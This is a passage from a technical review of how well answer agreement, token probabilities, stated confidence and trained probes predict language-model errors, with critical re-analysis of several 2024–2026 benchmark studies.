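Ngu and colleagues also used disagreement to choose between prompts. They wrote 20 prompts for each dataset, each containing 30 randomly selected questions with their answers. For every test question, they queried the model 20 times with each prompt and returned the majority answer from the prompt whose answers had the lowest diversity score.

On both CSQA and DRAW-1K, selection by entropy did better than 19 of the 20 prompts and matched the remaining one. Compared with the average prompt, it lowered the failure rate by 14% on CSQA and 45% on DRAW-1K. The test sets had only 100 questions each, so the improvement on CSQA amounts to about four questions. On the last-letter problems, where every prompt failed more than half the time, selection by entropy beat only 6 of the 20 prompts and did slightly worse than the average prompt. Selection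 by distance from the centroid was 18% worse than the average prompt on DRAW-1K.

The 45% improvement is a drop of 0.17 in the failure rate, which implies a fall from about 0.38 to 0.21. In a later experiment on DRAW-1K, however, the same method without chain of thought had a failure rate of 0.31. With 100 questions, the estimates are imprecise enough that a different random sample could account for much of that difference.

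In that later experiment, chain-of-thought prompts without selection also failed 31% of the time. Combining selection with chain of thought, using only three prompts, cut failures by more than 30% compared with either alone. These prompts contained task knowledge, because their worked examples came from the equations supplied with DRAW-1K.

Twenty prompts with 20 replies each require 400 model calls per question. Ngu and colleagues found that five prompts were enough on CSQA and two on DRAW-1K, which still requires 100 and 40 calls. They compared selection by diversity score against individual prompts and the average prompt. A harder test would compare it against a single majority vote over all 400 replies, which takes the same number of calls and needs no diversity score.

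### Answer instability in newer models

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All four are much more capable than GPT-3.5, although newer models had overtaken them by late 2026. Each model answered 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 handwritten instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits.

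The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five answers agreed (40 of 421) and 61.6% of the time when any of them disagreed (61 of 99). AUROC was 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.750 for Haiku, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.799 for Sonnet.

AUROC differed widely between the tasks behind these averages. It was 0.963 on the constraint prompts, 0.680 on maths and 0.656 on multiple choice. The parser is a more likely reason for the high value than the one Arana and colleagues give, which is that a constraint is either met or not. The parser extracts the model's answer for maths and multiple choice, but for the constraint prompts it checks whether the reply meets the constraint and returns "satisfied" or "not satisfied", which is also how the reply is graded.

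A system with such a check does not need entropy. If four of five replies fail the check, the majority answer is "not satisfied", and the check has already detected the error. Counting the failures would give an AUROC of 1. Entropy does slightly worse because it gives five passes and five failures the same score. The 0.963 therefore measures the value of an executable check without some of the information it provides.

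The constraint prompts also affect the results for each model. The published accuracies imply 101 errors, of which 30 are on constraint prompts, 59 on multiple choice and 12 on maths. Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each made ten of the constraint errors. GPT-4o made none, and its AUROC of 0.643 is close to what entropy achieved on maths and multiple choice. Arana and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's AUROC is low because it makes few errors, but Sonnet made only 19 errors to GPT-4o's 14 and has the highest AUROC of the four models.

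The ceiling that unanimous errors place on AUROC indicates roughly how entropy would do without the constraint prompts. An AUROC of 0.963 is possible only if the five replies were unanimous on at most 2 of the 30 constraint errors, so at least 38 of the 40 unanimous errors must be among the 71 on maths and multiple choice. On those tasks, where the parser didn't check the answer, the models therefore repeated more than half of their errors in all five replies, which limits AUROC to about 0.73. More samples would probably have revealed disagreement on some of these errors.

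Arana and colleagues also report that a system that withholds doubtful answers performs the same at every entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5, and conclude that the threshold needs little tuning. The performance is the same because, with five samples, the smallest possible disagreement is a 4–1 split, which has an entropy of 0.5004, so no question can score between zero and that value. Raising the threshold to 0.6 lets the system give the answers with 4–1 splits, and the published coverage and accuracy imply that slightly over half of those were wrong. Of the more divided answers, about four in five were wrong. The amount of disagreement therefore gave some information about errors beyond whether the samples disagreed at all.

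They also conclude that grouping answers by meaning adds no measurable benefit for structured answers. Their semantic entropy baseline grouped the same five replies by exact match after normalizing the format, without an entailment model. They acknowledge that this makes it functionally equivalent to their own score on such tasks. The two methods were therefore bound to produce similar results, which don't show whether grouping by meaning helps with free text.

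Finally, they used disagreement to decide when to ask a model to try again with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 80.6% without this "repair", 92.3% when they repaired only the 99 answers with disagreement, and 100% when they repaired every answer. 92.3% is 480 out of 520, exactly what they would get if every repaired answer was right and only the 40 unanimous errors remained. It is hard to believe that asking for reasoning corrected every error on MMLU, where the models' accuracy had been between 60% and 82%. Arana and colleagues caution that near-perfect accuracy on some tasks may have raised the overall figure, but that can't explain a perfect score on all of them.

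The token savings are also doubtful. Repairing only the answers with disagreement used 737,865 tokens, 22.5% less than the 951,624 used for repairing everything. If both totals include the five original replies, each repair used about 500 tokens and sampling took most of the total. Skipping the sampling and asking for step-by-step reasoning on all 520 would then need only about 264,000 tokens.

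## Benchmarks that compare agreement with token probabilities

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement among repeated answers predicts errors better than the token probabilities of a single answer, which take far less computation. The better predictor depended on the model. The correlation studies did not make this comparison, which requires both scores for the same questions and the same model.

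They tested 16 predictors on two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3. In one setting, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The table shows AUROC for the four small models on TriviaQA.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
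| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Degree score | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.701 | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.831 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |
| BSDetector | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.450 | 0.528 |

Every figure has a published margin of less than 0.01, so sequence probability's lead of 0.09 over the degree score on Qwen3-4B and the degree score's lead of 0.24 on Llama-3.2-3B are both much larger than the noise.

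The calibration figures suggest that answer length may explain the reversal. For Llama-3.2-3B, sequence probability has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.518. Both measures equal the share of right answers when every confidence is close to zero, so the model probably got about 52% right while assigning almost no probability to any of its answers. Long answers would have that effect. The smaller Llama model shows the same pattern but the Qwen models do not, so the Llama models seem to have answered in sentences where the Qwen models gave a name or a date. Perplexity did little better than sequence probability on the Llama models, perhaps because averaging over the whole answer hid the words with low probability.

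If this explanation is right, the results reflect answer format more than model family. Sequence probability works well on bare answers, and agreement works better when the wording can vary. Neither is clearly better on the other two datasets, GSM8K and HumanEval. The small models got only a few percent of GSM8K right without written reasoning, so most scores have margins of error of about 0.02 to 0.05. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and its margins are about 0.05. On Qwen3-4B, sequence probability (0.475) and the degree score (0.483) both did no better than chance on HumanEval.

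In Ou and colleagues' results, averaged over seven measures, three datasets and the four small models, the degree score and the closely related eigenvalue score rank first, followed by sequence probability. That average would mislead anyone choosing a predictor for short answers from a model like Qwen3-4B.

### Agreement and stated confidence in larger models

When a model returns no token probabilities, the alternative to agreement is verbalized confidence. Wang and Zhang compared the two using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, CoQA, multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the free-text answers.

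The table gives averages over all four models and the three datasets with free-text answers. A "stated distribution" is verbalized confidence in which the probabilities of the candidate answers must sum to one.

| Score | Model calls | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated distribution | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 0.156 |
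| Degree score | 6 | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Discussion among ten agents | At least 10 | 0.787 | 0.161 |
| Stated distribution, averaged over five samples | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

Wang and Zhang give no margins of error, but by a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.78 on 500 questions with 30% errors has a standard error of about 0.024. Averaging over twelve combinations of model and dataset would reduce this to roughly 0.01 if the results were independent. The differences among the better agreement scores are therefore too small to matter. The five-sample stated distribution's lead is probably real, since it beat the degree score in ten of the twelve combinations.

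On average, the degree score takes five more calls than a single stated distribution and raises AUROC by only 0.01. Averaging the stated distribution over five samples takes four more calls than a single one and raises AUROC by 0.05. A discussion among ten agents takes at least twice as many calls as this averaging and performs worse. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with the minority answer may give in to the majority, which can strengthen a wrong consensus.

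These averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Stated distribution, 1 call | Degree score, 6 calls | Stated distribution, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.765 | 0.798 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.809 |

For GPT-5-mini, a single call did better than the degree score with six, and repeating the call did not help. Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, so that scores based on similarity show disagreement where there is none. The model also made few errors on some datasets, about 25 out of 500 on CoQA, so the AUROC there has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap of 0.07 between its first two scores is probably more than noise, but it comes from one model.

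### Multiple-choice questions

Agreement did worst on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, the entropy of five sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.795 for a single stated distribution. Asking for the two most likely options with a probability for each reached 0.800 and beat entropy on all four models. This may be partly because a model can repeat a popular misconception in every sample while still stating a lower confidence. Ties between questions may also have contributed, since five one-letter answers allow only a few entropy values.

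Methods designed for multiple choice did best. One of them, T3, has the model write an explanation for every option and then compares the explanations. It reached an AUROC of 0.858. T3 may be useful mainly for predicting errors, since DeepSeek-V3.2 answered only 66% of questions correctly with it, compared with 78% when answering normally.

Results for agreement are similarly modest with newer models. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical exam questions (MedQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a 200-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The share of eight sampled answers that agreed with the majority had a median AUROC of 0.71.

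Their own score reached 0.78 with four samples. To compute it, they embed overlapping 30-word windows of the written reasoning and measure how close the second-to-last window is to each answer option. They chose that window because the last one usually restates the answer, whether it is right or wrong. They then combine this distance with the model's stated confidence and another model's judgement of the candidate answers.

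Boubnovski Martell and colleagues use correct answers to fit the distance score's one parameter, although they describe the score as needing no supervised calibrator. The score improves AUROC but saves little compute, because the extra judging, confidence and embedding calls bring the total close to that of eight plain samples.

Part of the gain could come from choosing different answers, because the combined score selects its own option instead of taking the majority vote. A separate control across 18 settings fixed the answer at the majority choice, and the combined score still led by 0.06. The comparison with semantic entropy is less fair. Entropy scored only 0.59 in a MedQA pilot with Gemini, but it was tested on predicting errors in the option chosen by the embedding method, not in the model's own majority answer.

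### Probabilities over long reasoning

Multiplying or averaging token probabilities is harder to justify when a solution runs to thousands of tokens, most of which restate the problem or do routine algebra. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this on competition maths with eight Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Scores that averaged token probability or entropy over the whole solution had a mean AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74. Earlier work tried to improve on such scores by multiplying only the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to the final answer. Li and colleagues replaced each of those probabilities with the same constant, and calibration generally improved. The number of selected tokens therefore seemed to matter more than their probabilities.

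This led them to a score based on counting. A smaller model from the same family reads the finished solution and predicts each next token. At every position, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. If $m$ is the number of tokens at which it exceeds a threshold, the confidence is

$$C = \max(0.95 - 0.09m,\ 0.05).$$

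The count alone reached an average AUROC of 0.753. Combining it with the solution's average token probability, by raising that probability to the power $m + 4$, gave 0.808 and ranked solutions better than either signal alone. A small model reads the solution once, and no repeated answers are needed. The method needs a little task knowledge, because Li and colleagues set each threshold using 100 problems from a maths training set.

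The main comparison has no agreement score, although Li and colleagues could easily have computed one from the 64 solutions they sampled to each contest problem for most models. It is therefore unclear whether the count would beat a simple vote. The large number of solutions also makes the results look more precise than they are, since one of the contests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

### Calibration

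Li and colleagues emphasize calibration and report an average ECE of 0.33 to 0.42 for the full-solution scores and 0.13 for the count. However, they calculated ECE on subsets with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Balancing the subsets barely affects AUROC, but it changes what ECE measures.

Gemma3-27B solved 89% of the problems in MATH-500, and its average token probability had an ECE of 0.445 on a balanced subset, where accuracy is fixed at 50%. That implies an average confidence of about 0.945, only five or six points above the model's accuracy on the full benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B solved 14% of AIME 2024, and its ECE of 0.440 implies an average confidence of 0.94, about 80 points above its accuracy on the full benchmark. The two ECEs are almost equal, although the first model's score would be roughly right in use and the second's badly wrong. The count's formula gives scores from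 0.05 to 0.95, a range that also happens to suit a test set in which half the answers are right.

Raw scores were also poorly calibrated in the trivia comparison, where ECE on TriviaQA ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 for sequence probability, from 0.38 to 0.74 for perplexity and from 0.19 to 0.50 for the degree score. Fitting a curve to graded answers could remove most of this error without changing the ranking of answers.

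Wang and Zhang used 50 graded questions to tune their methods, including how they convert agreement scores into confidences, but Ou and colleagues and Li and colleagues report ECE for raw token probabilities. The lower ECE for agreement in one benchmark (0.135) than for sequence probability in another (0.22 or more) is therefore not evidence that agreement is inherently better calibrated.

Better ranking can also come with worse calibration. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in a single answer had an ECE of 0.010 but an AUROC of 0.68. Asking the model five times for two candidate answers and averaging its stated confidence raised AUROC to 0.82 and ECE to 0.169. Since the model was right about 94% of the time, even occasional disagreement pulled the average confidence below its accuracy. A system that withholds doubtful answers would still work better with the five samples.

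### Combining the signals

The best methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark are combinations of signals, including one combination that they classify as verbalized confidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's stated confidence in a single answer seems to have averaged about 0.91, while its accuracy was 26%. When confidence was averaged over five samples, ECE was 0.319 and accuracy 28%, so average confidence cannot have exceeded 0.60. Averaging only the confidences stated for the chosen answer would not have lowered the figure so much, so the method must in effect count samples that gave another answer as zero.

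Under such a rule, if three of five samples answer "Paris" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5, or 0.48. The score depends on both agreement and stated confidence, which probably explains why it ranks answers better than either one alone.

Another combination, SteerConf, repeats the question with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answer are. It had the highest average AUROC in the benchmark, 0.826, but its ECE was 0.162. GPT-5-mini reacted so strongly to the cautious instructions that the ECE on CoQA rose to 0.44.

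Adding a signal can also make error prediction worse. In the trivia comparison, BSDetector, which gives 30% of the weight to the model's judgement of its own answer, was slightly better than the degree score on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it fell to 0.450 and 0.528, while the degree score stayed above 0.8. P(True) and verbalized confidence were also weak on the Llama models, which suggests that these small models cannot judge their own answers. A fixed weight does not adjust for this, and finding a better weight requires graded answers.

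Weighting groups of answers by their sequence probabilities, as Kuhn and colleagues originally proposed for semantic entropy, was no better than counting distinct meanings on any of the four small models. It was 0.04 worse on Llama-3.2-1B, where the probabilities of long answers were unreliable.

Adding a model's stated confidence to agreement improved error prediction in Wang and Zhang's tests, but Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found that it added information beyond their other two signals in only 6 of 18 settings. In Li and colleagues' tests on four maths contests, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.40. Combining it with the count of divergent tokens left AUROC unchanged and reduced ECE to 0.07. DeepSeek solved about half of these problems, so the balanced subsets distort these figures less.

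### Post-training and hidden reasoning

Post-training is the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it often made semantic confidence too high. Kadavath and colleagues found that it distorted token probabilities, but that adjusting a single temperature mostly corrected the distortion. Both findings concern calibration, and there is much less evidence about how post-training affects ranking.

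BaseCal, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, is meant to undo the effect by averaging the probabilities that the base model assigns to the tokens of the assistant's solution. This reduced average ECE only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39 (on balanced subsets, and without Qwen3-32B, which has no public base model). It made ranking worse on MATH-500, where AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The base model was scoring text that it had not written and might not have produced, so this result does not show that post-training improves ranking. None of these benchmarks compared agreement and sequence probability before and after post-training on the same questions, which would be a direct test.

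Several methods can't be used when a reasoning model hides its reasoning. Counting divergent tokens doesn't require the model's probabilities, since the count can come from comparing two open models on the text. The embedding method also needs only text. But both methods need the reasoning, or at least a written solution that reflects it, and a short final answer gives them little text to analyze.

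The two remaining methods are stated confidence and agreement between final answers. In these benchmarks, they can be compared under roughly these conditions only for GPT-5-mini, which does not return its internal reasoning. For that model, a single stated distribution did better than agreement. It is not known whether this holds for larger reasoning models. The question matters most for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which return no token probabilities.

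### Why the benchmarks disagree

The grading method can favour one signal over another. Earlier benchmarks often graded free text by word overlap with a reference answer, which can mark long correct answers wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words and has an overlap score (F1) of 0.29, so it fails a threshold of 0.3. Long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so sequence probability appears to predict the model's errors when it is partly predicting the grader's mistakes.

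Using a language model as the grader avoids this bias but introduces other errors, which distort the measured AUROC most when the tested model is accurate. Suppose a predictor has a true AUROC of 0.85, and the grader randomly mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the tested model is wrong 30% of the time, the measured AUROC is 0.80. If it is wrong 5% of the time, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.67. Grading errors could therefore account for some of the low scores on CoQA, where most of the models that Wang and Zhang tested were right around 90% of the time.

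Sampling settings mainly affect agreement scores. Wang and Zhang sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used 0.7, and a lower temperature tends to make more answers unanimous. When Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for Qwen3-4B, more samples improved the agreement scores but had no consistent effect on stated confidence. A benchmark that uses five samples therefore puts agreement at some disadvantage compared with one that uses twenty.

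Finally, asking a model for its confidence can change its answers. In the tests on maths contests, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5% of the problems with an ordinary prompt, but only 44.9% to 51.5% when the prompt also asked for confidence. A ranking of predictors does not show this drop in accuracy. On Wang and Zhang's free-text questions, the choice of confidence prompt made little difference to accuracy. On hard maths, developers may get better results by letting the model answer normally and asking for its confidence in a separate call.

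## Experiments with trained predictors, in their own domain and outside it

A predictor trained on graded answers usually separates wrong answers from right ones better than a label-free score does when the test questions resemble the training questions. With GPT-4.1 models, the gain averages about 0.03 in AUROC over the better of two label-free alternatives. In the experiments that tested predictors on a different kind of question from the one they were trained on, most or all of the gain disappeared.

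### Gains on familiar questions

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues measured how many graded answers a predictor needs for training. They used LoRA to adapt LLaMA and Mistral models to judge answers to a free-text version of MMLU, and varied the number of graded answers from 200 to about 20,000. Training on about 1,000 was enough to beat both the model's own true-or-false judgement and the agreement among ten samples. It was also almost as useful as training on 20,000, and the benefit of adding more diminished after about 5,000. Agreement was an easy baseline to beat because, although well calibrated in these tests, it ranked answers poorly.

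Also in 2024, Liu and colleagues compared a random forest trained on hidden states with several untrained scores. For Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, training raised AUROC over the best untrained score by about 0.02 on TriviaQA and by 0.04 to 0.05 on CoQA. For the older LLaMA2-7B, the gains were 0.12 on TriviaQA and 0.20 on CoQA. Part of that larger gain may come from the grading. Liu and colleagues marked an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3, a test that a long correct answer can fail. If LLaMA2-7B often wrote more than the question required, the classifier could have learned to flag long answers. This would fit their finding that Gemma-7B's hidden states predicted LLaMA2-7B's failures on TriviaQA better (0.925) than LLaMA2-7B's own did (0.897), since the hidden states of any model that processes the text can encode its length.

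A classifier can also use the model's replies to follow-up questions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes asking the model questions about its answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?", and training a linear classifier to predict correctness from the probabilities of the replies. The classifier needs only a correlation, so it can use the question about bias even though that question has no obvious connection with the correctness of a trivia answer. The conference version, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, describes the predictions as reliable and accurate on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

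Both versions describe the method as black-box, but its features are the model's top token probabilities, which many providers withhold. A developer could estimate these probabilities by sampling replies. With ten samples of a yes-or-no reply, the estimate would have a standard error of up to 0.16, and taking ten samples for each of twenty follow-up questions would require 200 calls.

The method of Mbacke and colleagues needs only text, and their August 2026 results cover newer models than most studies of trained predictors do. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set. Their classifier receives the grades of the model's answers to those 20 questions, the similarities, the model's stated confidence in its new answer and several agreement scores from 20 extra samples. They fit a logistic regression and a random forest and report the better one.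 The table gives AUROC averaged over GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Best agreement score | Classifier without agreement | Classifier with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.699 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| SciQ | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| SimpleQA | 0.639 | 0.761 | 0.659 | 0.774 |
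| Average | 0.720 | 0.711 | 0.734 | 0.792 |

The full classifier beat the better of the two label-free scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 on average. On Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, it led on all three datasets tested, by 0.004 to 0.034. Choosing the better classifier inflates these results slightly. On SciQ with GPT-4.1, the reported 0.911 is higher than the average for either logistic regression (0.903) or the random forest (0.906), so the choice must have varied between the five runs.

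The model's record on similar questions seems to contribute little. Adding it to stated confidence raised average AUROC by only 0.014, while adding the agreement scores as well raised it by another 0.058. The labels may therefore be useful mainly for weighting the two label-free signals, since agreement is much better on SimpleQA and stated confidence is much better on SciQ. This is uncertain because Mbacke and colleagues report no results for a classifier with both signals but not the record. They also don't compare their classifier with an untrained combination of the two signals, the type of score that did best in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, so some of the 0.03 gain might be available without labels.

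The datasets Mbacke and colleagues used each contain 4,326 to 10,000 graded questions, split among the reference set, training and testing. Someone with 200 graded answers would have few close neighbours to look up, and the researchers name this dependence on a large reference set as a limitation.

Training on labels doesn't guarantee an improvement, even on familiar questions. In the same tests, APRICOT, a trained predictor that uses embeddings of the question and answer, had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.54. Its ECE on SciQ with GPT-4.1 was 0.966, so it must have given almost no confidence to answers that were nearly all correct. Mbacke and colleagues ran it with its default settings and expect that tuning it for each task would help.

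### Verifiers and majority votes

A trained verifier can also choose which of several sampled answers to return, which a majority vote does without labels. A verifier with a high AUROC as an error predictor is not necessarily good at this. An error predictor compares answers to different questions, so it can do fairly well just by recognizing hard questions, but that doesn't help it choose among ten answers to the same question.

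An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues indicates how much a predictor can learn from the questions alone. They replaced a model's answers with wrong options but kept the original grades, so the content of an answer was no longer related to its grade. A model trained with LoRA on these examples did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a model trained with LoRA on the real answers. A probe's respectable AUROC may therefore come largely from differences in how often questions are answered wrongly, with little contribution from whether a particular answer is right.

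A verifier that judges the answers can overturn a wrong majority. Suppose three of ten solutions reach the right answer and seven share a wrong one, and a system returns the answer whose solutions have the highest total verifier score. The right answer wins if its solutions score, on average, more than 7/3 times as high as the others. Average scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would be enough, since the totals would be 2.4 and 2.1. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would be 1.8 and 2.8, and the system would return the wrong answer.

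Returning the highest-scoring solution is riskier with many samples. If each wrong solution independently has a 1% chance of outscoring every right one, the verifier has a 5% chance of choosing a wrong solution when there are five of them, and a 63% chance when there are a hundred. This is one possible explanation for the drop in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates. More samples don't harm a majority vote in the same way. They make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, which helps only if that answer is right.

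When all ten solutions share the same wrong answer, a verifier cannot improve the choice, though its low score may still flag the error.

### The same questions with another model

Grades collected from one model can help predict another model's errors. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, examined this with a logistic regression that uses how similar a model's answers are to one another when its prompt is altered. In their example, a passage describes Normandy as a region of France, and the model must say which country Normandy is in. It answers "France" when a sentence is repeated, "Denmark" when some sentences are reordered, and "Norway" when common words such as "the" are removed.

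In reported tests on Flan-UL2, Llama-13B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4, the method beat earlier black-box scores by more than 10% in AUROC in some cases. On a given dataset, the same features were important for different models. A regression fitted to one model's graded answers also worked on the others without new labels.

Kapoor and colleagues found something similar with a different type of predictor. After training, Mistral-7B predicted LLaMA-2-7B's errors better than LLaMA-2-7B predicted its own. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings did about as well as probes on the models' hidden states.

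These results are encouraging for a team that updates its model while its users keep asking the same kinds of questions. Pedapati and colleagues kept the dataset the same in their transfer experiment, so the results don't show whether a predictor would still work if users started asking about something else.

### The same model with other questions

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of how probes perform on questions unlike their training data. The study trained over 2,000 probes using a framework called ProbeDrift, which keeps the test questions fixed while the training data becomes less and less like them. Every main training set has 1,800 examples. The short-answer tests use SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, where answers average about two words. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios (PRR) for a simple neural network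 trained on hidden states from a middle layer, then for three untrained scores.

| Predictor and training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe, 200 examples from each of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Probe, one other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Probe, three summarization datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Probe, one summarization dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
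| Sequence probability, untrained | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Degree score, untrained | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy, untrained | 0.51 | 0.53 |

For Llama, the probe beat sequence probability by 0.06 when trained on labels from the same dataset, but fell behind by 0.11 to 0.31 when trained on labels from elsewhere. For Gemma, the probe was worse than sequence probability even when trained on labels from the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other predictors that use training data, some of which include sequence probability. Across the 11 predictors, two models and four kinds of unfamiliar training data, only one of the 88 results on short answers beat sequence probability, by 0.02.

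The decline is not perfectly regular. Training on summaries worked better than training on MedQUAD, a single question-answering dataset, although question answering is nominally the same task. MedQUAD consists of medical questions, so the subject still changes considerably. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes of subject, answer length and difficulty.

Sequence probability requires token probabilities, so the main comparison does not apply to models such as GPT-6 Astra that return none. The untrained consistency scores in the paper's appendix are more relevant to those models. The degree score, which needs only repeated answers, matched sequence probability on Llama and trailed it by 0.08 on Gemma. On both models, the degree score and semantic entropy did better than every predictor that was trained on another kind of task and did not include sequence probability.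 The best of those predictors reached 0.46 on Llama and 0.35 on Gemma. A builder with graded answers only from another kind of task would therefore have done better to ignore them and sample repeated answers, though this takes more model calls.

On long answers, none of the untrained scores worked, and labels helped only when they came from the dataset being tested. The test sets were two collections of news articles to summarize and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, with answers that averaged 37 words. Sequence probability had a PRR of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, and the degree score had 0.10 and 0.07. The middle-layer probe reached 0.32 on both models when trained on the same dataset, but only −0.05 to 0.12 otherwise.

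That conclusion depends partly on the grader. The results above use AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. On PubMedQA with Llama, Stacey and colleagues also trained and tested the probe with grades from GPT-5. PRR rose to 0.69 on familiar data and was still 0.46 after training on summaries. But when they tested the probe trained on GPT-5's grades against AlignScore, PRR fell to −0.08, even on PubMedQA. Against a word-overlap measure it was −0.35, so the probe tended to rate answers as more doubtful when they overlapped more with the reference. The graders evidently score different qualities. Some of Llama's PubMedQA answers are a bare yes or no, which AlignScore scores low but GPT-5 may not. A probe trained on either grader's scores can learn which kinds of answer that grader scores highly, and this may carry over to new questions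 better than knowledge of the facts does.

Hidden states still carry information about correctness when the subject changes, but that information seems to be arranged differently. Stacey and colleagues found that simple linear probes did well when trained and tested within each dataset. A linear probe learns one direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that direction may be different on another dataset. On PubMedQA, the direction fitted to PubMedQA's training data had a rank correlation of 0.35 with answer quality, while the directions fitted to other datasets had correlations of −0.07 and −0.09.

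If this is the cause, more labels from other datasets or tasks should not help much, and they didn't. With four times as many training examples, the Llama probe's PRR on a smaller group of datasets rose from 0.36 to 0.40 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 when it was trained on another task. With only twice as many, the PRR after training on another task fell from 0.30 to 0.17, so the changes are probably mostly noise.

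Some design choices barely affect a probe's performance on familiar questions but matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe that used only the answer's last token had a PRR of 0.57 on its own dataset, and one that averaged over all the answer's tokens had a PRR of 0.58. When trained on another task, they scored 0.09 and 0.25, respectively. Probes that used hidden states from the last layer also transferred poorly. For Llama, a last-layer probe scored 0.54 on familiar short answers but −0.14 when it had trained on three summarization datasets. Testing only on held-out questions from the training dataset would not reveal the weakness of either design.

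Stacey and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses the probe on familiar questions and shifts towards sequence probability as the hidden states move further from the training data. On short answers, it scored 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma on familiar datasets, slightly better than either component, and matched sequence probability in the three settings furthest from the test data. The hybrid ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, so in this form it cannot score answers individually as they arrive. It also did poorly on long answers, because sequence probability was not useful there. A text-only version could measure distance with embeddings and fall back on the degree score, but they did not test one.

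### Studies that report good transfer

Stacey and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found that probes transfer badly. In a 2025 study by Orgad (who also co-wrote the Stacey paper) and others, probes rarely beat untrained scores on unfamiliar data. In a 2024 study, probes failed on statements containing negations. But Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 13 studies that tested probes on unfamiliar data, and seven of these reported that their own method beat every baseline on average.

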